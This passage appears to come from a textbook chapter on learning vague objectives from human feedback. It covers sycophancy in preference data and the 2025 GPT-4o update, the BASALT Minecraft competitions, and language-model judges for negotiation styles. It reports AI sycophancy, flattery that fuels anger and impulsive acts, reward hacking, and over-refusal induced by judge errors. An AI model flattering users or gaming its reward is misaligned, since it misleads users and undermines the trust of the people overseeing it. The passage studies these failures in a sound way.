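Some of these patterns appear in the human choices used to train the reward models. When only one of two replies used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. People and the reward models both chose the more sycophantic reply about half the time, but the language-model judges, all from 2025 or earlier, chose it in roughly 75–85% of cases. The flattery in the rewritten replies was quite blatant. For example, one told the user how "insightful" a question about exercise was. People might prefer replies with less obvious flattery, especially about something they care about.

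### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

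In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI explained that it had wanted to improve the model's default personality but had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more technical account. The update had combined several changes, including how the model used memory and recent data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

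OpenAI called this an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal and left the other changes in place, so how much the signal contributed to the problem is unknown. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still described the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

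A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single reply, whereas Christiano and colleagues collected choices between alternatives. The rating also comes from the person the reply addresses. Unlike someone watching whether a robot lands upright, a user who has just described a quarrel has a stake in hearing that they were right.

OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness. The company gave the update to a small group of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which suggested that people liked the model. If users reward flattery, such a test will tend to approve a flattering model. OpenAI's other automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable user data.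 OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release.

### Whether people prefer agreement to accuracy

Researchers had looked for this bias in preference data before the GPT-4o episode. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes a regression that used 23 features to predict which of two replies people would choose. It was right 71.3% of the time on pairs not used to fit it, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held constant, people were somewhat more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs, and also more likely to choose a truthful one.

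Later studies had to separate sycophancy from ordinary kindness. *ELEPHANT* (2025) covers 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026) points out that ELEPHANT's scoring treats warmth as a sign of sycophancy. Someone training a considerate agent would probably want that warmth, so ELEPHANT's results show that people prefer gentle replies and give little reason to think they prefer false ones.

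Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether users' claims deserved agreement. They took up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model then judged whether the claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. Its judgements matched people's about 92% of the time in two checks covering 398 examples altogether. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more with the claim, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

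| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and in all three datasets the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference occurs where agreement is appropriate, as with valid factual claims. The large exception is Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on replies from competing models. When its users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, they preferred the more agreeable reply much more often than the less agreeable one. An agent trained on those votes could learn to side with a user who had treated someone badly.

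The three datasets differ in who made the choices. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users, and the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF were told to choose as if they had written the requests. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since that person may share the mistake. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture but does not establish it, because the datasets also differ in topics and instructions.

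Even preferences that look harmless can mislead a reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when a dataset is full of valid claims, people may have good reason to prefer responses that agree with those claims, but the model may still learn to favour agreement in general.

The person in the conversation may also misjudge how it affects other people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic replies 0.38 points higher in quality and were more inclined to return to the model. They also became more convinced that they had been right in a conflict, by 1.08 points, and less willing to repair it, by 0.53 points. A reward based on their ratings would have favoured the replies that made them less willing to make amends.

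### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira and colleagues tested reward models on questions in which the user suggests an answer, usually a wrong one. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think so but are not sure. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They scored the replies with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

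This proportion is probably imprecise. The language model wrote the two groups of replies under different instructions, so they may differ in style as well as accuracy, and the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging tone. Not every prompt contains a mistake, either; one asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Even so, the result is worrying for a method that is supposed to reward accuracy. The largest of the three reward models also did no better than the smallest.

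Shapira and colleagues also worked out what happens when a policy trains on such a reward. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each reply y by a factor that grows with its reward r(y):

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) × exp(β r(y)),

where β sets how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 30% of its replies, and agreement earns exactly 1 more than correction. With β = 1, agreement rises to 54%, because 0.3 × 2.72 is 0.82 and 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.7) is 0.54. With β = 2, it rises to 76%. If correction earned 1 more instead, agreement would fall to 14% and then to 5%. A model that almost never made the mistake to begin with would change little. Starting from 1%, the first step would take it to only 2.7%.

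To test this prediction, the researchers had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward models had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. A small average bias in the preference data can therefore make a model much more sycophantic on some questions and less so on others.

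### Varied comparisons, stated reasons and fresh feedback

More varied comparisons can separate features that usually occur together. In the earlier example, asking people to choose between a false reply with thanks and an honest reply without thanks would show which matters more to them. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried something similar. They took pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, rewrote the rejected reply to include it and still labelled that reply as rejected. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had already chosen sycophantic replies less often than people did, and the new pairs widened this gap. This counts as a failure only if people's votes are the right standard for judging flattery.

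Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a broader range of raters and a better balance between claims that deserve agreement and claims that need correction. Such balancing is limited because people cannot vary a feature they have not thought of. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can learn sycophantic agreement from comparisons on neutral subjects, depending on which other model wrote the replies, so inspecting the topics would not reveal the problem.

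Raters could also state their reasons. If the rater of Alice's negotiations adds that Alice gave up the hat, message length is no longer a likely explanation for the choice. But the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't include reasons, and researchers who collect them do not always use them. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked most of their raters for a written justification but computed disagreement from the votes alone. A language model can use explanations attached to examples. The reasons may still be incomplete, since a person who enjoyed a compliment might sincerely say that the reply was clear.

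Fresh feedback prevented the endless rallies in *Pong* because the program that made the choices had access to the true score and could rate the new behaviour lower. The thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o episode also came from current users, but when users like being flattered, collecting their ratings more often adds to the bias. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 1 would keep agreement at its original 30%. They derived this correction mathematically and did not test it in training. It also requires a detector that can distinguish agreement from neutrality, and an agent could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

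## Minecraft tasks defined by a sentence and demonstrations

A person can also convey a vague objective through a demonstration, which is a recording of every action they take while carrying it out. The MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks) competitions of 2021 and 2022 tested how far demonstrations and a short written description could replace a reward function. Entrants built agents for the video game Minecraft, and people watched videos of the agents to decide which had done better.

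### Four tasks and their unwritten conditions

Minecraft players explore a world of blocks and build whatever they like. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, chose it because the game gives little hint of what an agent should do. Many Atari games give such hints, since an agent that plays badly dies, and agents driven only by curiosity can reach high scores. An agent controlling the simulated robot Hopper reached about a third of an expert's score with a constant reward, because it earned more the longer it survived. Christiano and colleagues had tested their method on Atari games and Hopper, so some of their success may have come from the choice of tasks.

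The agent had four tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in a village. In 2022 it had between three and twelve minutes per task, and ending the episode while facing the waterfall counted as taking the photograph.

Some requirements are easy to check, such as a pen with a gate and at least two animals of the same kind. Others depend on taste, such as a "beautiful" waterfall, a "scenic" picture, and a house "in the style of the village" in an appropriate location. For the house, the organisers preferred slight deviations to an exact copy of a neighbouring one.

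The most social requirement is "Don't harm the village". The organisers' examples of harm were taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. They allowed the agent to reshape the ground around a house to make room for its pen. They did not say whether it could block a villager's door, though most people would assume it shouldn't. An agent that stood still would cause no harm, so a reward for harmlessness alone would fail, much as a reward for equality alone did in the dispute over the hat.

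### What an agent can learn from recordings

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the recordings from the 2022 competition. The BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset contains 13,928 videos totalling 361 hours. Twenty paid contractors made most of them. The dataset pairs each frame with the player's keyboard and mouse actions.

The simplest way to use such data is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict what the person did. It adjusts π to maximise

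Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the person's action in state sₜ and the sum runs over all recorded steps. This needs no reward, but it gives every step the same weight. An average waterfall demonstration lasts 84 seconds, or about 1,700 steps at 20 per second, and pouring the water takes up very few of them. A policy that never poured any could still predict almost every action correctly. The cloned agent that the organisers supplied as a baseline in 2021 behaved much like this: it walked towards existing waterfalls but rarely made one. A negotiator cloned from considerate people could fail similarly if their consideration lay in one concession among dozens of routine messages.

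Cloning also copies the players' lapses. In 67 of the recordings, a player found a cave and then went looking for others instead of stopping. A few players finished a waterfall and stared at it until time ran out. A person would probably recognise these as lapses, but the training formula treats them like any other behaviour.

*BEDD* counts 95% of the demonstrations as successful, but this means only that the player ended the episode before dying or running out of time, not that the waterfall was beautiful or the village was unharmed. Even a perfect demonstration doesn't record the player's reasons, such as whether they walked around a wheat field to protect the crop or because they happened to be going that way.

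### How people ranked the agents

In 2021, Shah and colleagues took what they called a "no-holds-barred" approach to how entrants built their agents, and prohibited little beyond extracting hidden information from the game. Entrants could write rules by hand, label images, imitate the demonstrations or ask people for feedback during training. The organisers retrained the leading entries to check them, using up to four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback.

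To judge the entries, the organisers ran the agents in the same test worlds and showed pairs of videos to people who had read the task description. Each judge chose the player that had done the task better, or declared a draw. A rating system called TrueSkill used these choices to estimate each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate was. A win raises the estimate, especially against a higher-rated opponent, and the estimate moves less as more comparisons make it more certain. Like the Bradley-Terry model, TrueSkill derives a single scale from pairwise choices.

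To combine the four tasks, the organisers converted each rating x into

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings on that task. They then averaged the results. The lower limit of 1 matters when all the agents perform alike. If σ is 0.2 and two agents differ by 0.2, dividing by σ would turn this small difference into a full point, while the limit leaves it at 0.2. A score of 0 is roughly average for the group, so scores from different years are not comparable.

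### Hand-written rules, imitation and feedback

The top three teams in the 2021 competition had similar average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while the behavioural cloning baseline scored −0.21. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that another round of judging might have changed the order of the three teams. None of them used live human feedback.

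The winner, KAIROS, relied heavily on its designers' knowledge. The team labelled about 82,000 images to train a classifier that recognised caves, mountains, animals and other features. A hand-written program used the classifier's output to switch between subtasks. Imitation taught the agent to walk to suitable places, and scripts handled much of the rest. Obsidian, which came second, relied on imitation throughout. Its policy had memory, which helped it stay near a new waterfall and end the episode instead of wandering off.

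NotYourRL, the third-place team, tried to learn a reward from comparisons but ran out of time to collect them from people. It instead generated them with rules that ranked human clips above agent clips, agent clips above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The resulting reward model predicted these rankings with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but training on it produced no visible improvement. One likely reason is that a model can distinguish a skilled player from a random one without learning what makes a good animal pen. The team submitted an agent trained only by imitation.

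For the 2022 competition, the organisers wanted to encourage learning from feedback. They gave entrants VPT, an OpenAI model that could already move around Minecraft, and a new baseline that adapted VPT to each task by behavioural cloning. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes the baseline's trouble with longer tasks to its short window of past observations, which left it unable to carry out long-term plans.

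*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for the 2022 entries, two expert human players and an agent that acted at random. The table shows a selection of these scores.

| Player | Average | House | Waterfall | Animal pen | Cave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.34 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.52 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 1.94 |
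| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| voggite | 0.06 | −0.18 | 0.43 | −0.20 | 0.21 |
| Cloned baseline | −0.32 | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| Random agent | −1.35 | −1.16 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.80 |

GoUp won by combining learning with hand-written scripts. A version of VPT moved the agent, image detectors found caves, animals and flat ground, and the scripts built the pillars, walls and doors of a house. UniTeam searched the demonstrations for the moment most similar to the agent's current situation and copied what the person did next. Voggite gave rare actions more weight in imitation, which addresses the failure to pour water, and added some hand-written rules.

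All three remained far behind people. GoUp beat the baseline by 1.05 points but trailed the weaker human by 1.44. The scripts helped most on the waterfall and house tasks, where a fixed sequence of actions produces a recognisable result.

In 2022, KAIROS switched to combining imitation with a reward model fitted to people's choices between videos. It scored slightly below the baseline, as did KABasalt (−0.38), which also aimed to learn from preferences. Both won research prizes for their ideas. KABasalt had to put effort into making incompatible software work together, so its result is weak evidence against the method. Still, neither competition showed that human feedback could teach these tasks better than imitation and hand-written code.

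### What the judges said about their choices

*BEDD* also contains the 3,049 comparisons behind the 2022 scores, made by 65 crowdworkers who had passed a short test on Minecraft. Besides choosing the better player, they answered questions about particular qualities, such as whether a player building a house had harmed the village and whose house better matched the village's style. These answers can show weaknesses that are not visible in an overall score. For instance, GoUp made waterfalls almost as reliably as the human players, but chose worse locations and took worse pictures.

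The judges also had to explain each choice in at least 100 characters, which helped the organisers remove careless answers. Some explanations show judges applying standards that were not in the description. In one waterfall comparison, neither player finished the task, and the judge preferred the one who "seemed to know how to navigate". Another judge chose a player who had built a house from the wrong type of block, apparently because any house was better than none. These are sensible choices between poor attempts, but a reward model trained on many of them might learn to reward competent walking more than style. It would also learn little from the dataset about how to choose between two good houses, since most of the agents could not build one.

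*BEDD* does not report how often two judges of the same pair agreed. The closest available evidence is the proportion of draws, which was 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% each for pens and houses. In 2021 it was about 80% overall. The drop may reflect better agents, but the organisers had also switched from a small group of contractors to crowdworkers. Fewer draws mean that judges saw a difference more often, but two judges could still disagree about which of the pair was better, so it is unclear how far people shared a standard for a "scenic" picture.

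### Newer agents and simpler tests

Agents have since improved on the easier tasks. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced Mirror, a method that learns from videos of human play without a reward or a record of the players' actions. One model, trained on those videos, generates a short video of what should happen next. A second model predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce it, and the agent tries them. The second model then trains on what those actions did, whether or not they produced the intended result. The agent gets its goal from the demonstrations and learns to pursue it in about five hours of play.

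The researchers tested Mirror in eleven worlds per task and compared it with GoUp's scripts and with people.

| Task | Mirror | Mirror trained with recorded actions | GoUp | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 91% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

With eleven worlds, the difference between 36% and 45% is one success. Every other learned method in the comparison failed completely at waterfalls, and no learned method succeeded with pens or houses.

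The percentages come from fixed criteria instead of human judges. A waterfall counts if the agent pours the water and ends the episode facing it. Ryu and colleagues chose such criteria to compare methods fairly, but the test no longer measures whether the waterfall is beautiful. GoUp's houses, for example, pass 91% of the time, close to the human rate, but the 2022 judges placed GoUp only about halfway between an average entry and the human players. *Game-TARS* (2025), which presents a general game-playing agent, also uses success rates and reports 72% on a set of Minecraft tasks that involve acting in the game world. Such figures show progress in following instructions but do not show how people would judge the way an agent carries them out.

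### When the judges define the task

In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues called human evaluation an "unavoidable evil" because any other measure would probably require the formal specification that these tasks lack. They were not much worried that judges might overlook something important, because entrants were supposed to optimise for the judges' decisions. Those decisions therefore defined a good house, even if the organisers had something else in mind.

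The proposal suggests treating words such as "fair" similarly in AI regulation. A law could require developers to train systems to match what a reasonable person would understand by the word, instead of defining it. The difficulty would then be choosing the person. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with training systems to promote users' well-being. People may reasonably disagree about well-being, and the training can match only a particular person's view.

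Defining a task by people's judgements makes evaluation slow and expensive. The 2022 BASALT comparisons took 273 hours and cost $14,849, or nearly $5 each. Christiano and colleagues taught backflips with 900 comparisons of short clips, which took people less than an hour. At the BASALT judges' average of about five minutes per comparison, the same number would have taken 77 hours. One comparison for each of the roughly 30,700 negotiations in Liu and colleagues' training run would cost about $150,000 at the BASALT price.

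The expense also meant that teams couldn't reliably tell whether the judges would consider a change to their agent an improvement. In 2021, a public leaderboard ranked agents using comparisons by volunteers and other entrants, but it collected too few comparisons, and its ranking was completely different from the final one.

Signals that are easier to collect than human judgements bring back the problem of proxy rewards. *BEDD* suggests monitoring the number of right mouse clicks, a rough measure of how many blocks a player has placed. People building houses make about 180 of these clicks, but an agent could match that by placing blocks in a heap. Milani and colleagues warn against training on such measures. They hope that models trained on the judges' answers can provide quick feedback during development, with people still making the final evaluation.

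Another option is to have a general-purpose model judge the recordings. *BrowserArena* (2025) tested this with agents that carry out tasks on websites. On 25 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the same result as the original human judge 68% of the time and o4-mini did so 58% of the time, both well below the rate at which people agreed with each other. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79% when it read a written log of the agents' actions without the animations of their screens. Both models are now old and the sample is small, but the result suggests that a model may judge text records, the form negotiations already take, more reliably than visual ones.

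## A language model as judge of fairness and negotiating style

At nearly $5 per comparison, the BASALT judges were too expensive to use throughout an agent's training. A language model can read the record of a negotiation in seconds and answer a question about it at little cost. In 2023, Kwon and colleagues proposed using such answers directly as the reward, so that people could specify a negotiating style with a few annotated examples, given once before training. Their judge was a version of GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT. The experiments are therefore dated, but they still come closest to testing whether a language-model judge can teach an agent to be "versatile" or "compromising".

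### From a transcript to a reward of 0 or 1

The judge reads a prompt made of four pieces of text. The first, ρ₁, describes the task, for instance that Alice and Bob are negotiating over books, hats and balls. The user supplies ρ₂, which conveys the objective through a description or a few annotated examples. A program writes ρ₃, a record of the episode the agent has just finished. The last piece, ρ₄, is a question, such as "Is Alice a versatile negotiator?" The reward is

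r = g(LLM(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + ρ₄)),

where the plus signs join the texts and g is a program that turns the judge's answer into a number. The answers in the annotated examples all begin with "Yes" or "No", which leads the model to reply in the same form. The program looks for these words and converts "Yes" to 1 and "No" to 0. In the rare cases where it found neither, the researchers skipped the episode.

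In one illustration, the user's example has Alice propose to keep the book and the hat, and later the book and a ball. The label is "Yes" because her proposals differed. In the new episode, Alice asks for the book and the hat, Bob asks for the hat, and Alice asks for the book and the hat again. GPT-3 answers "No", so the reward is 0. The training algorithm updates Alice's policy, she plays another negotiation, and its record replaces the old one in the prompt. The other three parts of the prompt stay the same, and the user does not need to look at the new negotiations.

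The judge answers once, at the end of the episode, and its answer replaces the points that players normally earn. An agent trained to be stubborn is therefore rewarded for a good deal only if the deal also makes it look more stubborn.

Kwon and colleagues wrote a precise rule for each objective and used it only for evaluation. Labelling accuracy is the proportion of the judge's rewards that match the rule. Agent accuracy is the proportion of the trained agent's behaviour that satisfies the rule. The table gives averages across each task's objectives and three training runs.

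| Task | Labelling: judge | Labelling: baseline | Agent: judge's reward | Agent: baseline's reward | Agent: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

In the Ultimatum Game and DealOrNoDeal, the baseline is a small neural network trained to predict the labels from the same few examples, without the explanations. In the matrix games, the baseline is GPT-3 with the objective removed from the prompt. "True reward" means that the agent trained directly on the researchers' rule.

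### When to refuse an insulting offer

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Both get nothing if it is rejected. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they find unfair. Kwon and colleagues trained responders for five imaginary users. One user rejects anything below 30% of the sum, and another rejects anything below 60%. Two reject unfair offers, one if they are below $10 and the other if they are below $100. The fifth rejects everything except an equal split.

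GPT-3 and the small network did about equally well with ten labelled examples and no explanations. With one example and an explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate while the network, which could not read the explanation, got worse. When the researchers removed the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by about 32 points and agent accuracy by about 29. They concluded that explanations are critical and that a single explained example is enough.

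The prompt that Kwon and colleagues print shows why the explanation mattered so much. A proposer offers 22 cents out of $10, and the responder rejects it. They label this outcome desirable and explain that 22 cents is less than $3, which is 30% of $10. This gives the judge the user's threshold. Without the explanation, the judge couldn't tell this user from one who insists on 60%, since both would refuse 22 cents. The set of ten examples does distinguish the two users, because it includes one where the responder rejects $5.79 and the outcome is labelled undesirable, whereas the 60% user would have approved of the rejection.

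GPT-3 could thus apply a threshold that someone had written into a sentence. This is convenient for people who cannot program, but a person who knows that the limit is $3 does not have a vague objective. The harder case is a user who feels that an offer is insulting but cannot say what the limit is. The test with ten unexplained examples is more relevant to that user, and there GPT-3 had no clear advantage over an ordinary classifier.

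### Objectives given only by name

The second experiment used no examples. In a matrix game, two players each choose an action, and the pair of actions determines both rewards. Kwon and colleagues used four well-known matrix games, including Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and listed the four possible outcomes of each in the prompt. They then asked GPT-3 which outcomes had the greatest total welfare, gave equal rewards, were fair in the Rawlsian sense or were Pareto-optimal. The prompt began a definition of the term, which GPT-3 had to complete before choosing. The correct answers for their version of Chicken are as follows.

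| Rewards | Greatest total welfare | Equal rewards | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1–3 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3–1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 0–0 | no | yes | no | no |

GPT-3 completed three of the four definitions correctly. For Rawlsian fairness, it described the least a player could get if the other player maximised their own reward, which is only partly right. It also made mistakes when applying definitions it had stated correctly. Labelling accuracy averaged 0.61, where an answer counted as accurate only if it included no wrong outcome.

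Kwon and colleagues also shuffled the payoffs, so that each pair of actions led to a different outcome than in the textbook version of the game. This should make no difference to a judge that applies a definition, because 2–2 is equally fair whichever actions produce it. Yet naming the objective improved labelling accuracy by only 36 points with shuffled payoffs, compared with 48 in the usual order. They suspect that GPT-3's training data included these games and that the model relied partly on the familiar layout. A current model would very probably get such simple arithmetic right in any order, so this result is weak evidence about judges today.

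The agents had an average accuracy of 0.88, higher than that of GPT-3, which judged them. If GPT-3 approves one correct outcome and one incorrect one, its answer scores zero, but the agent may still settle on the correct outcome. All agents trained for total welfare or equality reached an outcome that satisfied their objective, as did 75% of those trained for the other two objectives.

The set-up makes this result less impressive. In Chicken, the outcome in which both players get nothing satisfies equality, so an agent that learned to choose it would count as fully accurate. Equality had the same defect in the dispute over the hat. The agent also had no opponent, because it chose both players' actions when it picked one of the four outcomes. Cooperation is difficult in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the other player may betray you, which could not happen here. The experiment therefore tested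 whether a name is enough to select the right cell of a table, not whether an agent could treat someone with different interests fairly. Kwon and colleagues had also tuned the wording of the prompt on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four games in the evaluation.

### Four styles from three negotiations each

DealOrNoDeal was the most demanding of the three tasks, because GPT-3 had to judge whole negotiations. The agent, Alice, first learned to imitate human negotiators, then trained against a fixed partner, Bob, on 250 pools of objects, with GPT-3's answers as the only reward. For each style, the prompt contained three negotiations, each with a label and a short explanation. The researchers sampled these negotiations from an agent trained to score points and made sure the labels were not all the same.

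The table shows the rule Kwon and colleagues used to score each style and how the trained agents behaved on average. Distinct moves are the share of Alice's moves in a negotiation that she made only once.

| Style | Rule | Alice's points minus Bob's | Distinct moves | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Alice never makes the same proposal twice | +0.17 | 99% | 98% |
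| Push-over | Alice gets fewer points than Bob | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | Alice gets more points than Bob | +2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | Alice repeats a proposal | +1.36 | 52% | 82% |

Three examples were enough to produce four different kinds of negotiator. Agent accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for agents trained on the rule itself and 0.33 for agents trained by the small network. The network needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3's labelling accuracy. Using GPT-3 therefore spares people a lot of labelling, though a network trained from scratch on three examples is a weak baseline.

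The judge's reward sometimes worked better than the rule it was imitating. Competitive agents trained on the rule more often failed to reach a deal, and the resulting 0–0 score does not give Alice more points than Bob. Kwon and colleagues attribute such reversals to reward hacking or to chance during training, and chance is a good enough explanation given three runs per style.

In sample negotiations over a book, a hat and three balls, the competitive Alice rejects Bob's claim to the hat and the book, insists on the hat and the balls, and wins 10–3. The push-over Alice accepts the same claim and loses 3–10. The stubborn Alice keeps asking for the hat and one ball, while Bob keeps asking for the hat. She finally gives up her claim to the ball, but Bob refuses, and both get nothing.

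That last negotiation counts as a success under the rule for "stubborn" because Alice repeated herself. The working mother who wants a stubborn agent to win her a better wage would disagree, since the agent is rewarded for repetition whether or not it achieves anything. The stubborn agents did better than Bob on average, but their results varied widely.

### When a labeller is accurate and teaches nothing

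The results for the "versatile" style show a problem with using labelling accuracy as a measure. GPT-3 and the small network labelled this style about equally accurately, but the agent trained on the network's labels failed to learn it. The network had labelled 96% of the negotiations "No", which was usually correct because about 70% of them were not versatile.

Suppose that 30 of 100 negotiations are versatile. A labeller that always answers "No" gets 70 right, but every negotiation then earns 0, so a policy-gradient algorithm has no better-than-average negotiation to reinforce. A second labeller also gets 70 right, but it errs at the same rate on both kinds of negotiation, answering "Yes" to 21 of the 30 versatile ones and 21 of the 70 others. Versatile negotiations now earn 0.7 on average and the others 0.3, so training will gradually favour versatility. The network's labels were close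 to those of the first labeller. It answered "Yes" to four negotiations in every hundred, so it could have rewarded at most four of the 30 versatile ones.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when Kwon and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-2's labelling accuracy was on average 24 points higher than the network's, yet agents trained with it were slightly less accurate than those trained with the network. Checks of a judge before training should therefore measure its accuracy on positive and negative cases separately, especially when the desired behaviour is rare at the start, as considerate behaviour may well be in an agent that has so far trained for points.

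Even a few mistakes by the judge can also do a lot of damage if they follow a pattern. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, carried out 814 training runs in which models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or abstain. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorised that answer and little else changed, but when the judge was wrong about a whole kind of question, the error spread to new questions of that kind. Yue and Vance raised the model's refusals from 5% to 90% by changing twelve verdicts. This happened even with a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did, so measuring its leniency would not have revealed the problem.

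A similar failure could occur with negotiations, although they are not factual questions. If a judge occasionally misreads a conversation, the errors will mostly cancel out, but if it answers "No" whenever Alice refuses an offer, she will learn never to refuse. This could happen even if refusals were a small fraction of the cases used to test the judge.

### Explanations that contain the rule

Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 examples with explanations that were close to definitions of the styles, although they state that they provided only examples and no definitions. In the prompt for "stubborn", the explanation for the positive example is that Alice "repeatedly suggested the same proposal", and the explanation for both negative examples is that she did not, which restates the scoring rule. "Competitive" and "push-over" were even easier to judge, because the record of each negotiation ends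 with both players' points and GPT-3 only had to identify the larger number.

The researchers varied one part of the prompt at a time for the "stubborn" style to find out which part mattered most. The original prompt had a labelling accuracy of 0.97.

| Change to the prompt | Average labelling accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synonyms for "stubborn": "headstrong", "obstinate" and the rare "froward" | 0.91 |
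| New example negotiations, with mixed, all positive or all negative labels | 0.93 |
| Different explanations, including poor ones and none | 0.79 |
| Small network, for comparison | 0.58 |

Changing the negotiations did little harm, even though some versions had no negative example or no positive one, so the judge evidently did not need the contrast between them. Poor or missing explanations did the most harm. Together with the 32-point drop in the Ultimatum Game, this suggests that GPT-3 relied mainly on the explanations, with the negotiations as illustrations. The test covered only one style, whose explanation can be short and exact, since "She repeated her proposal" settles the label for any negotiation. For a vaguer style, an explanation such as "She was considerate of Bob's situation" might be accurate and still not settle the next case.

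The rules only approximated the meanings of the words. An Alice who makes no proposals and accepts Bob's first one never repeats a proposal, so she counts as versatile. The case to be judged in the prompt for "stubborn" is a negotiation of this kind, in which Bob claims all three balls, Alice agrees at once, and she gets 1 point to his 9. Few people would call this "versatile". The agents in the experiment did not end up negotiating this way, since their scores stayed close to Bob's, but the rule would not have prevented it. Likewise, Alice counts as a push-over even if she gets 9 points to Bob's 10.

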